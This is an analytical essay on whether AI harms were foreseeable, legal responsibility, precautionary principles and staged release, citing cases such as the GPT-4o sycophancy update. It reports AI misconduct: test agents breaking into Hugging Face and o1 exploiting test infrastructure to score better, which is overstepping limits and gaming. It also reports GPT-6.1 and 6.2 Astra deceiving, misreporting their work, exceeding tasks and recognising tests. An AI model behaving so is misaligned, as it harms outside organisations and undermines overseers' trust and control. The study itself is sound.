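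OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI's written rules for its models also discouraged it. An update to the model nevertheless added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

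OpenAI tested the update, but not for sycophancy. Its standard tests of behaviour looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none named sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' unease, though that approval was weak evidence of whether the model was sycophantic, because people tend to enjoy being flattered.

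OpenAI therefore foresaw the general risk. It did not foresee how badly this update would behave, largely because it had not run a test it had good reason to run. Its decision to overrule the testers is easier to defend. Experts who try many updates probably feel that something is slightly off fairly often, and OpenAI has not said how many of the updates that felt off turned out to be fine.

### Emotional reliance on chatbots

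The warnings about emotional reliance are much older. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. He was alarmed by how readily people confided in it, and ten years later he wrote a book about his worries. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind listed risks from language models, including the danger that people would treat a humanlike chatbot as a person and rely on it too much.

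OpenAI knew about this risk too. In August 2024 its safety document for GPT-4o described testers who used language that might show a bond with the model, such as telling it that this was their last day together. OpenAI said the matter needed more study, but in May 2025 it admitted that it had not yet added its research on emotional reliance to its pre-release checks. It also said that using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had been less common even a year earlier.

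It is much less clear how much harm reliance causes. In a four-week trial of 981 people, published in 2025 by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, those who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers randomly assigned only whether people used text or voice and what they talked about, not how long they spent, so lonely people may have chatted more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On the other hand, Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, and 3 per cent said it had stopped them thinking about suicide. That survey had no comparison group either.

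In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is more than a million people a week. The estimate does not measure whether ChatGPT makes them safer or less safe.

Families have taken some of the worst cases to court. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle this and several similar cases, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and OpenAI denied responsibility. OpenAI also said that August that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could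 weaken in very long ones. A company that tests mainly short conversations would miss that weakness, and people who rely on a chatbot emotionally are likely to have long conversations.

Developers had therefore foreseen that some users would become attached. Whether a company disregarded the danger depends on what its staff reported and how the company responded. Outsiders mostly learn these facts when a court orders the company to hand over documents.

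### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, and many of them broke into the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an opinion piece by a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, reports that the agents took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them. OpenAI did not realise for several days that its own agents were responsible. An independent investigation by METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

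OpenAI had seen a small example of this almost two years earlier. Its September 2024 safety document for the o1 model described a hacking exercise that was broken, so the model could not solve it in the intended way. The model got the answer through the test's own infrastructure instead. OpenAI therefore knew that a model under test might go outside the exercise to get a better score.

The cooperation among hundreds of agents seems new. Hammond and colleagues had warned about collusion between AI systems in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), but such a general warning would not have led OpenAI's engineers to expect 700 agents to attack another company. This kind of breach was foreseeable, though perhaps not its scale. To judge whether OpenAI disregarded the risk, we would need to know what its staff had been told, before the test began, about weaknesses in the agents' isolation.

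None of these four harms was unforeseeable, but all four are well-known cases, and journalists and lawyers look hardest for ignored warnings in famous cases. Emergent misalignment is a better candidate for something unforeseeable, since the experts Betley's team surveyed did not predict it. But researchers discovered it in an experiment rather than through an incident that hurt someone.

### How researchers and developers look for harms

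In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) use the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's distinction between a failure of nerve, when a forecaster can't believe that a new technology is possible, and a failure of imagination, when a forecaster accepts the technology but pictures its future too simply. They think that failures of nerve are now rare among AI researchers but failures of imagination are common.

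In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required every paper to discuss its possible effects on society, good and bad. Boyarskaya and colleagues read these statements in 35 papers. Some researchers treated wide adoption of their method as a benefit in itself. Others blamed any future harm on careless engineers or malicious users, or wrote as though only war and mass disasters counted as harm. Some did better, admitting uncertainty or describing specific ways their method could fail.

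*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers. In about 10 per cent of papers, the researchers effectively declined to write one, which the rules allowed for very theoretical work. The average statement was 169 words long and used synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. These counts are a crude measure, since a writer can use a positive word while describing a danger. But researchers who want reviewers to accept their paper have a reason to play down its harms. The conference dropped the separate statement the next year and gave researchers a checklist instead.

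OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had the longest statement, at 4,337 words. In it, OpenAI discussed deliberate misuse, bias and energy use at length, and listed fraudulent academic essays among the likely misuses more than two years before ChatGPT reached schools. Emotional reliance did not fit under any of those three topics, because a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night is not misusing it.

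Interviews suggest why so many of the statements were thin. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or related fields. All 20 said researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work. Eighteen had already experienced such consequences, yet none looked for them proactively, and four said they spent no time considering them.

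They gave various reasons. Several relied on their university's ethics board, although these boards protect people who take part in a study and don't review a technology's later effects on society. One thought her research didn't raise such concerns because it aimed to reduce an existing harm. Others doubted anyone would use a prototype, but one of them put a demonstration online and was surprised when the public submitted more than a million inputs designed to make it fail. The scientists also said they lacked a method and their careers depended on publishing quickly. All 20 were academics with some experience in industry, but the interviews don't show how AI companies work.

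### Whether AI tools and wider participation help

A method can help people think of more harms. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that appears beside the window where a developer writes instructions for a language model. It finds news stories about similar AI systems that went wrong, then uses a language model to suggest who might use the new product, who else it might affect and how it could hurt them. The developer can edit these suggestions and add her own.

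The researchers recruited 42 people at Google who had written such instructions. Each first spent up to ten minutes listing, without help, possible harms from an AI system that summarises emails. They then thought about a different product using Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a document combining existing guides, with 14 people using each. Finally, they listed harms without help again, this time for an AI system that summarises articles.

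| Aid | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Existing guides | −0.14 |

People in all three groups also changed how they thought. At first most started from technical faults, such as a wrong summary, but afterwards more of them started from a user and a situation. In a further task, some participants considered a tutor that answers mathematics questions. After the tool mentioned teachers, one participant realised that teachers might struggle to fit the tutor into their lessons.

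Seven raters, four of whom had helped write the study, judged the harms on the longer lists to be no more likely or severe on average. But their agreement was only slightly better than chance, at 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. These ratings are too unreliable to show whether the extra harms were worth finding. The study also doesn't show whether the habit lasts, because all the tasks took place in one session.

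*RiskLens* (2026) describes several other tools of this sort, including AHA!, built by Buçinca and colleagues. Given a planned use of AI, AHA! writes short stories about how the system might misbehave towards different people, leaving the resulting harm blank. In a 2023 study, Buçinca and colleagues asked both paid members of the public and a language model to fill in the blanks. Together, they produced a more varied set of harms than either did alone.

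Kieslich and colleagues (2024) asked 119 news readers, technology developers and content producers to write scenarios about how generative AI might harm the news, and the groups expected different harms. This is some evidence that asking more kinds of people produces a broader list. None of these three studies tracked which harms later occurred. A broader list is better if it includes the harm that happens, but it also takes longer to read and test.

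### Checking the lists against incidents

A few researchers have compared the risks developers list with recorded incidents. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined about 460,000 model cards, the documents developers write to describe models they share on Hugging Face. Only 14 per cent had a section on risks, and 96 per cent of those sections were exact copies of others. The researchers drew 2,863 distinct risks from the remaining sections and compared them with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms.

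Developers mostly wrote about technical problems such as bias and the model's limitations, and these accounted for more than half of the recorded harms. Academic researchers put more emphasis on effects on society and governance, which accounted for fewer than 15 per cent. Both groups neglected fraud and manipulation, which are common in the database. Rao and colleagues suggest this is because such harms depend on how people choose to use a model. But they compared categories across the whole collection, and many of the incidents happened before developers wrote the cards, so the study doesn't show whether anyone predicted the harms that occurred.

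*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) checked whether companies had disclosed a type of risk before an AI incident involving it. American law requires publicly traded companies to disclose risks that could matter to investors. Using 24 types of risk, the study matched 1,901 incidents to the reports that the companies involved had filed before and after. In 44.8 per cent of cases, the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand. In half of the cases, the company disclosed it neither before the incident nor in its next report.

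The reports covered 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. For example, Alphabet had disclosed the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search results cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent.

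This study tests disclosure better than it tests foresight, because a company may know about a risk and leave it out if investors wouldn't care. Disclosing a type of risk is also weak evidence of foresight. Almost half of the valid matches depended on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, and a company that mentioned all 24 types would have a match for every incident. Incident collections are also incomplete. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that they have a reporting bias, and slow harms such as weaker algebra skills rarely make the news.

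### "Unintended" as an excuse

Parvin and Pollock (2020), in *Unintended by Design*, object to how people in technology talk about "unintended consequences". They imagine a conversation, based on several of their own, between a scholar and a man excited about controlling a city's traffic by computer. He explains that the system could clear a path for ambulances. She mentions mass surveillance and hacking, and asks what good it does to reach the hospital sooner if the patient still has to wait there. He replies, "Sure. There are always unintended consequences," and sits back as though that had settled the matter.

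Parvin and Pollock argue that people now use the phrase "unintended consequences" for harms they could easily anticipate but consider someone else's responsibility. They add that the same people are quick to take credit when a side effect turns out to be good.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the withdrawn update, says that qualities such as trying to be supportive can have "unintended side effects". That phrase doesn't indicate that staff had already discussed the risk. OpenAI disclosed those discussions in a longer account a few days later.

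Developers can reasonably reply that they receive many warnings and few come true. The former cybersecurity chief writing in the Oman Observer recalls the engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* and the studies that predicted a tsunami at Fukushima. But people remember those warnings, like Henderson's about lead, because they came true, and she concedes that not every warning justifies drastic action. Allmendinger and colleagues counted the incidents that companies had failed to disclose, but not the disclosed risks that never led to an incident, so their study can't show how often such warnings come true.

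Even so, a warning that is probably wrong can be worth checking. Suppose teachers send the algebra tutor's makers 50 different warnings, and one of them will come true and do £500,000 of harm. If an engineer can check each warning for £1,000, the company should check them all, because it will spend £50,000 to avoid a loss ten times as large. If the only way to act on a warning is to cancel the product, the company can't act on all 50. The reply is therefore stronger against demands to stop a release than against requests for a test. For example, OpenAI could have tested GPT-4o for flattery without cancelling the release.

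### Who is responsible for what nobody foresaw

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn cause a problem for our usual ideas about blame.

1. We hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it.
2. Control requires that she can predict, at least roughly, how the machine will behave.
3. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, in principle, predict everything it will do after it learns from new situations.
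4. So for some of its actions, nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible.

Matthias did not expect people to give up such machines, so he thought society would have to either accept this gap or find a new way to assign responsibility.

Matthias's argument is strongest when nobody could have predicted even the kind of harm. It is weaker when a developer could predict the kind of harm but not the particular action, as in the four cases above. The developer also controls whether to release the machine. English law makes the keeper of a tiger liable for the injuries it causes, even though he can't predict whom it will injure. But Matthias could answer that having to pay for an injury is different from deserving blame for it.

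Courts have long handled similar questions through negligence law, which requires people to take reasonable care to avoid injuries they could reasonably foresee. The standard is what a reasonable person in the same position would have expected, so a company can't escape liability by proving that it never thought about the danger. The encyclopedia article *Unintended Consequences* says more generally that people may be responsible for effects they should have anticipated.

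British judges have also had to decide how narrowly to describe a harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because anyone could have expected a child to burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody could have expected an explosion. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), an anaesthetic paralysed two patients in 1947 because disinfectant had seeped into it through invisible cracks in the glass. Lord Denning said that the court "must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles," and the hospital was not liable because doctors at the time did not know that this could happen.

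American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, using a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A person is negligent if she fails to take a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the injury and L is the size of the loss. For each warning about the algebra tutor, P × L is 0.02 × £500,000, or £10,000, which is more than the £1,000 that a check would cost.

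The EU's AI Act of 2024 will require developers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as those of intended use, though its duties for these systems do not apply yet. The Act defines such misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. If the algebra tutor fell under these rules, its makers could not ignore copying just because they had told pupils not to do it.

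Nobody has settled how to judge what was reasonably foreseeable for a new kind of AI system. Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025), in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, propose looking at how the developer searched for harms. A regulator would ask whom the developer consulted, what methods it used and what it did about the harms it found, and would hold the developer liable for skipping a step or doing one badly. This would protect a careful company from being judged in hindsight. But a company could also produce the right documents without searching very hard, as thousands of copied model cards suggest, and Katzman and colleagues acknowledge this danger.

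The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) requires an injured person to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. The damage can be a medically recognised psychological injury, which could matter in cases about chatbots, but not a decline in a skill such as algebra.

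A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible while the product was under its control. It doesn't matter whether the manufacturer had that knowledge. OpenAI could hardly use this defence for a flattering model released in 2025, since researchers had already published tests for sycophancy. A company whose fine-tuned model began behaving maliciously in 2024, before anyone had reported emergent misalignment, would have a better argument. The injured person could reply that the company would have discovered the problem by asking its model a few ordinary questions.

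An English case under the previous directive suggests that the defence will seldom cover rare failures of a known kind. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when doctors knew that some blood carried the virus but had no test to identify it. The judge held that the defence did not apply because the risk was known. A language model's makers are in a similar position when they know it will occasionally give dangerous advice but can't tell which reply will contain it. English decisions do not bind courts in the EU, though, and those courts may read the new directive differently.

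Each EU country can also restrict the defence. It may keep an existing law that makes manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects, or pass a new one for particular types of product if this is proportionate and in the public interest. Under the previous directive, Finland and Luxembourg did not allow the defence for any product, and Spain excluded it for food and medicines. If those rules stay in place, a company may have to compensate a user in Luxembourg for a defect that no one could have discovered, but not a user in Spain injured by the same defect.

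## When precaution is justified if effects cannot be foreseen

Courts decide who pays for a harm after it happens, and some harms are too large for any company to pay for. Somebody therefore has to decide before a system is released whether to go ahead, wait or restrict it, usually without knowing what it will do. Precaution means accepting a loss now to guard against a harm that nobody has yet shown will happen. The people who lose out are often those the system would have helped.

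### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can still control a technology in its early stages, but can't know enough then about its harmful social consequences to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

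*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could predict the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today anyone can see the damage, but other technologies have come to depend on the car, so changing it means changing them too. Collingridge called this growing dependence entrenchment. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects show only once people have put it to use, scaled it up and built it into social and economic life.

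A model that runs on its maker's servers is unusually easy to change. OpenAI, for example, began to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update within days. But whatever people build around a model becomes hard to undo. During the algebra tutor's first term, its makers can rewrite it overnight and hardly anyone will mind. After five years, schools may have closed their homework clubs and stopped buying textbooks. Withdrawing the tutor would then hurt pupils, even if it was harming their algebra.

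Collingridge's dilemma is a tendency with exceptions. People sometimes know enough early on. Clark warned about lead from exhausts before leaded petrol went on sale, but the authorities failed to act. Late control can also work, as when governments phased out CFCs after half a century of use. Croy adds that few technologies are as new as the car was in 1908. Someone predicting the effects of the electric car in 1990 had decades of experience with cars. Most AI models also follow similar earlier ones, which is why OpenAI could forecast some of GPT-5.4's behaviour from conversations with GPT-5.2. The dilemma is worst when a model lets people do something quite new.

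### Keeping decisions correctable

Collingridge followed Popper in holding that people can never fully justify a decision and should expect to make mistakes. He did not think better prediction would solve the problem, so he advised people to choose the option they could most easily correct. He considered a decision easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the damage is small and they can soon repair it.

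Genus and Stirling think later writers quote Collingridge's dilemma much more often than they use his advice. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and choosing options with low fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost. He also wanted people to keep examining technologies that were already entrenched. The tutor's makers could follow this advice by starting in ten schools, signing contracts for one term at a time, and asking teachers to keep their old worksheets.

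Collingridge expected organisations to resist correction. Competition can narrow the options until every firm is perfecting the same product. Experts can become attached to a technology, particularly when one expert dominates a field. Genus and Stirling mention Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

Croy objects that ease of correction costs money, and that Collingridge can't say how much to spend on it. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of a system to monitor air pollution they did not foresee. Some mistakes will be trivial, and an urgent goal, such as a treatment for AIDS, may justify a less flexible approach. Croy also argues that if people were as ignorant as Collingridge claimed, they might as well choose between paths at random. He concludes that prediction comes in degrees, and that developers should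 make sure some of the options they pursue are correctable.

Croy is right that precaution means giving something up, but a builder can often tell that a step is irreversible without knowing what harm might follow from it. A company that publishes a model's weights can't get them back, whether the trouble turns out to be fraud, bioweapons or something nobody has thought of. A builder can therefore use Collingridge's advice to decide where to be careful, even about harms she doesn't know of, but she can't use it to decide how much to give up for that care.

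### Weak and strong precaution

Governments have tried to decide how careful to be by adopting a precautionary principle, which comes in weak and strong forms. The standard weak form is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments agreed to at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this principle, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone measures against environmental degradation, but only where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage and the measures are cost-effective.

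A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin in 1998. Their statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises a threat of harm to health or the environment, however small, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. It does not mention cost-effectiveness, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. No AI company could meet that burden if it meant proving that a model is harmless, since even 3,000 test conversations without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of one in 1,000.

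The legal scholar Cass Sunstein does not object to the weak form of the precautionary principle. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that the strong form forbids every option, including inaction. A government that bans nuclear power because of the risk of accidents may end up burning more coal, which also kills people. A regulator that tests drugs for longer protects patients from side effects, but other patients die waiting. If any threat of harm is enough to forbid an option, the strong form forbids all of these policies. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice vivid dangers and overlook the rest, and because they mind losing what they have more than missing what they might have gained.

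Soft Machines' *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* makes a similar complaint. It considers whether the responsible course might be to stop innovating and share existing technology more fairly, but argues that failing to innovate is irresponsible too. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes the point personally in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalling that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

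One way to defend the precautionary principle is to limit it to catastrophes. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner borrows three conditions from John Rawls for choosing the option with the least bad worst case. The people deciding must have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face a realistic chance of an unacceptable outcome under the other options. Sunstein himself accepts a version of the principle for catastrophic risks.

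Gardiner's conditions are hard to apply to AI because people disagree about the second one, that decision-makers care little about the gains they would give up by being cautious. Someone who mostly wants a better search engine may meet that condition, but Amodei doesn't, because he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also fears that if companies like his stop, authoritarian states will build the technology first. If he is right, caution could also lead to catastrophe, and comparing worst cases no longer clearly favours it.

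Other defenders of the principle argue that precautions should be proportionate. The European Commission's 2000 guidance says that precautionary measures should fit the level of protection sought, take account of the costs and benefits of both action and inaction, and change as evidence comes in. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), adds that a version of the principle must not forbid the precaution it recommends. Suppose a regulator blocks a medical AI system because it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing serious harm. If blocking the system is at least as likely to cause serious harm, the same standard also forbids blocking it, and the regulator needs a more demanding standard.

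This answers Sunstein, but the principle now gives much less guidance by itself, because someone has to compare the harm a precaution might prevent with its drawbacks.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed how to make this comparison when a choice is irreversible and more information may arrive later. Arrow and Fisher considered the development of a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards, but the same reasoning applies to an AI system.

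Suppose a new system has a 90 per cent chance of bringing a gain of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of causing an irreversible loss of 100. The company can release it now, abandon it, or wait and lose 1.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 | −1 |
| Abandon | | 0 |
| Wait, learn the truth, release only if safe | 0.9 × 10 − 1 | 8 |
| Release now, if the company can reverse the release and lose only 5 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 | 8.5 |
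| Wait, learn nothing, then abandon | 0 − 1 | −1 |

If a company had to either release the system now or never release it, it should never release it. Waiting is much better than either option, because the company still gets the gain in the nine cases out of ten where the system is safe. But if the company could reverse the release and limit the loss to 5, it should release at once, since it would lose more by waiting than it would save. If the company learns nothing while it waits, the only effect of waiting is a loss of 1.

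This reasoning applies even if the company does not dislike risk. Arrow and Fisher showed that even someone indifferent to risk should count the lost chance to learn against an irreversible choice. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

More generally, let q be the chance of harm, L the loss and c the cost of waiting. If waiting reveals the truth, it saves q × L on average compared with immediate release, so it is better when

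c < q × L.

This has the same form as Learned Hand's test for negligence. A builder may not need to know the odds very well to apply it. If release could cause an irreversible loss of 100 and waiting causes a loss of 1, waiting is better than immediate release whenever the chance of harm is above 1 per cent, so an engineer who puts the chance at 5 per cent and one who puts it at 30 per cent can agree to wait. If the company can limit the loss from release to 5, the chance has to be above 20 per cent for waiting to be better.

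Real tests are imperfect. Suppose that waiting allows the company to run a test that passes every safe system but catches only 80 per cent of harmful ones. Waiting is then worth 9 − 2 − 1 = 6. If the test catches half of the harmful systems, waiting is worth 3. If it catches fewer than one in five, the company would do better to abandon the system without testing it. A harmful model that recognises tests may pass them, which can remove most of the value of waiting.

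Waiting can also be worthwhile if the company learns nothing but uses the time to improve its safeguards. If this cuts the chance of harm from 10 to 4 per cent, the wait is worth 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 100 − 1 = 4.6.

Economists who apply this reasoning to climate policy point out that the cautious option may also cause irreversible losses. A patient who dies during a delay cannot benefit from the system once it is released. If each month of waiting reduces the expected gain by 1, nine months eliminate it. A company or regulator that delays a release should therefore say what it expects to learn and by when.

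The calculation also works only for harms that someone has thought of. In 1930 nobody could have estimated q for the damage CFCs would do to the ozone layer, and a year's delay would not have changed that. For such harms, the builder can only follow Collingridge's advice to avoid steps she can't reverse.

### How often precautions turn out to be needless

If most warnings are false, companies and governments that act on them will give up a great deal for little benefit. In *The Precautionary Principle and False Alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that people had described as false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated as a precaution and later evidence had shown that the regulation was unnecessary.

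Only four cases qualified as false alarms: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and the maize disease southern corn leaf blight. Most of the others were real risks, unresolved cases, alarms that had led to no regulation, or cases where avoiding one risk had created another. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is a poor reason to avoid precaution.

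The four false alarms among the 88 cases can't be used to estimate how often precautions prove needless, because the cases came from a list of ones people already disputed, not from all precautionary regulations or a random sample of them. The four also exclude unresolved cases, some of which may be false alarms that nobody has yet shown to be false. Once a government bans a product, hardly anyone pays to study whether it was safe, so needless bans are harder to discover than needless harms.

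Sceptics who count unproven warnings differently get a very different result. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *But Is It True?* (1995), reviewed the evidence on environmental scares, such as the one over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, and judged that most had little support. Much of the disagreement is about who should get the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is poor. Hansen and Tickner's study is good evidence that critics of precaution have exaggerated their list, but a company can't use it to predict what share of its own warnings will be false.

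The four false alarms also did harm. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and about one in 100,000 of them developed a form of paralysis called Guillain-Barré syndrome as a result. Saccharin carried a cancer warning in the United States from 1977 until 2000 because it had caused tumours in rats, but later research found that the process responsible did not apply to people. The vaccinations could not be undone for the people they injured, and the saccharin warning took 23 years to remove. Collingridge's advice therefore applies to precautions too. A six-week delay with a date for a decision is easier to correct than a ban that nobody has to review.

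### Acting on speculative harms

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks some harms are too speculative to deserve this much attention. In *If and Then* (2007), he criticises a habit in discussions of nanotechnology. A writer begins by saying that if some remarkable device became possible, such as an implant that vastly improved the mind, society would face a grave ethical problem. By the end of the argument, readers are worrying about the problem as though the device were on its way. Nordmann argues that ethical concern is scarce, and that people who devote it to imaginary technologies neglect what engineers are doing now.

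In a 2008 reply, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that an unlikely future can still deserve attention if much depends on it and thinking early would help. According to Genus and Stirling, Nordmann later suggested that people give up on comprehensive knowledge of the future and look for alternative scenarios and technical options. This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep options open.

Nordmann's complaint is fair when nobody can describe the steps that lead to the harm, but it doesn't apply to every future harm. Molina and Rowland's 1974 warning about CFCs also concerned the future, but it gave the chemical reactions, which other scientists could test. The United States acted on it years before anyone reported severe ozone loss.

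Speculative harms can also become real. A few years ago, AI agents breaking out of a test and into other companies' computers would have been an example of Nordmann's "if". KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents during 2026 in which models belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside organisations' computers during tests. People can still disagree about how much worse such incidents might become.

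### Learning by gradual release

Some AI developers have argued that the best way to learn about a system is to release it gradually. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that gradual release gives people and institutions time to adapt and lets the company correct its mistakes while the stakes are fairly low. He added that the balance of benefits and risks could shift, and that OpenAI would then change its plans. Amodei's remark about putting a model in front of a million people also supports gradual release.

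Altman claims that waiting inside the laboratory teaches too little. Suppose the company first offers the system with a 10 per cent chance of a loss of 100 to 1 per cent of its users, and this trial reveals whether the system is harmful. If the loss shrinks in proportion to the number of users, the company risks losing 1 instead of 100. The trial is then worth 9 − 0.1 = 8.9, or 7.9 if making everyone else wait loses another 1. That is almost as good as learning the truth in the laboratory, and far better than a laboratory test that finds nothing.

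The weak point is the assumption that fewer users means a smaller loss. This is reasonable for flattery or bad algebra teaching, because each user suffers separately. It fails for a system that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a single user could cause the whole loss. The trial would then be worth 9 − 10 − 1 = −2, which is worse than abandoning the system. A trial also has to last long enough for the harm to appear, and the company has to notice it. The misuse that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 came years after its staged release had ended.

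Gradual release and withholding therefore suit different harms, and a company can use both for the same model by offering most of its abilities and restricting the dangerous ones. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. In one of OpenAI's own tests, which used recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and the engine that runs its scripts, the model ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts, against 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI tightened the limits on requests for help with hacking. It admitted that this would hinder some legitimate research into security flaws and that the new model was less useful than the old one even for permitted security work, so the precaution also burdens some people who are trying to protect computers from attack.

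### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release an earlier version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had dropped the plan. Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its limits.

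The decision is a fairly easy case for precaution. OpenAI was acting on faults it had measured, so Nordmann's objection doesn't apply, and a delay of some weeks is easy to reverse. OpenAI also didn't withhold the model merely for being powerful. In October it released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra to all its paying ChatGPT subscribers, although Terra also met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI said that Terra was more likely than the model it replaced to stay within its task and to be honest about its limitations.

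The effect of the wait is harder to judge. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Infobae reports that the new model's descriptions of its work omitted obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra's did. In early tests, the new model was also worse at resisting attempts to get round its rules and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals and said it was investigating the omissions. The company may have fixed the worst faults of GPT-6.1 Astra in those seven weeks, but outsiders would need results for both GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests to know.

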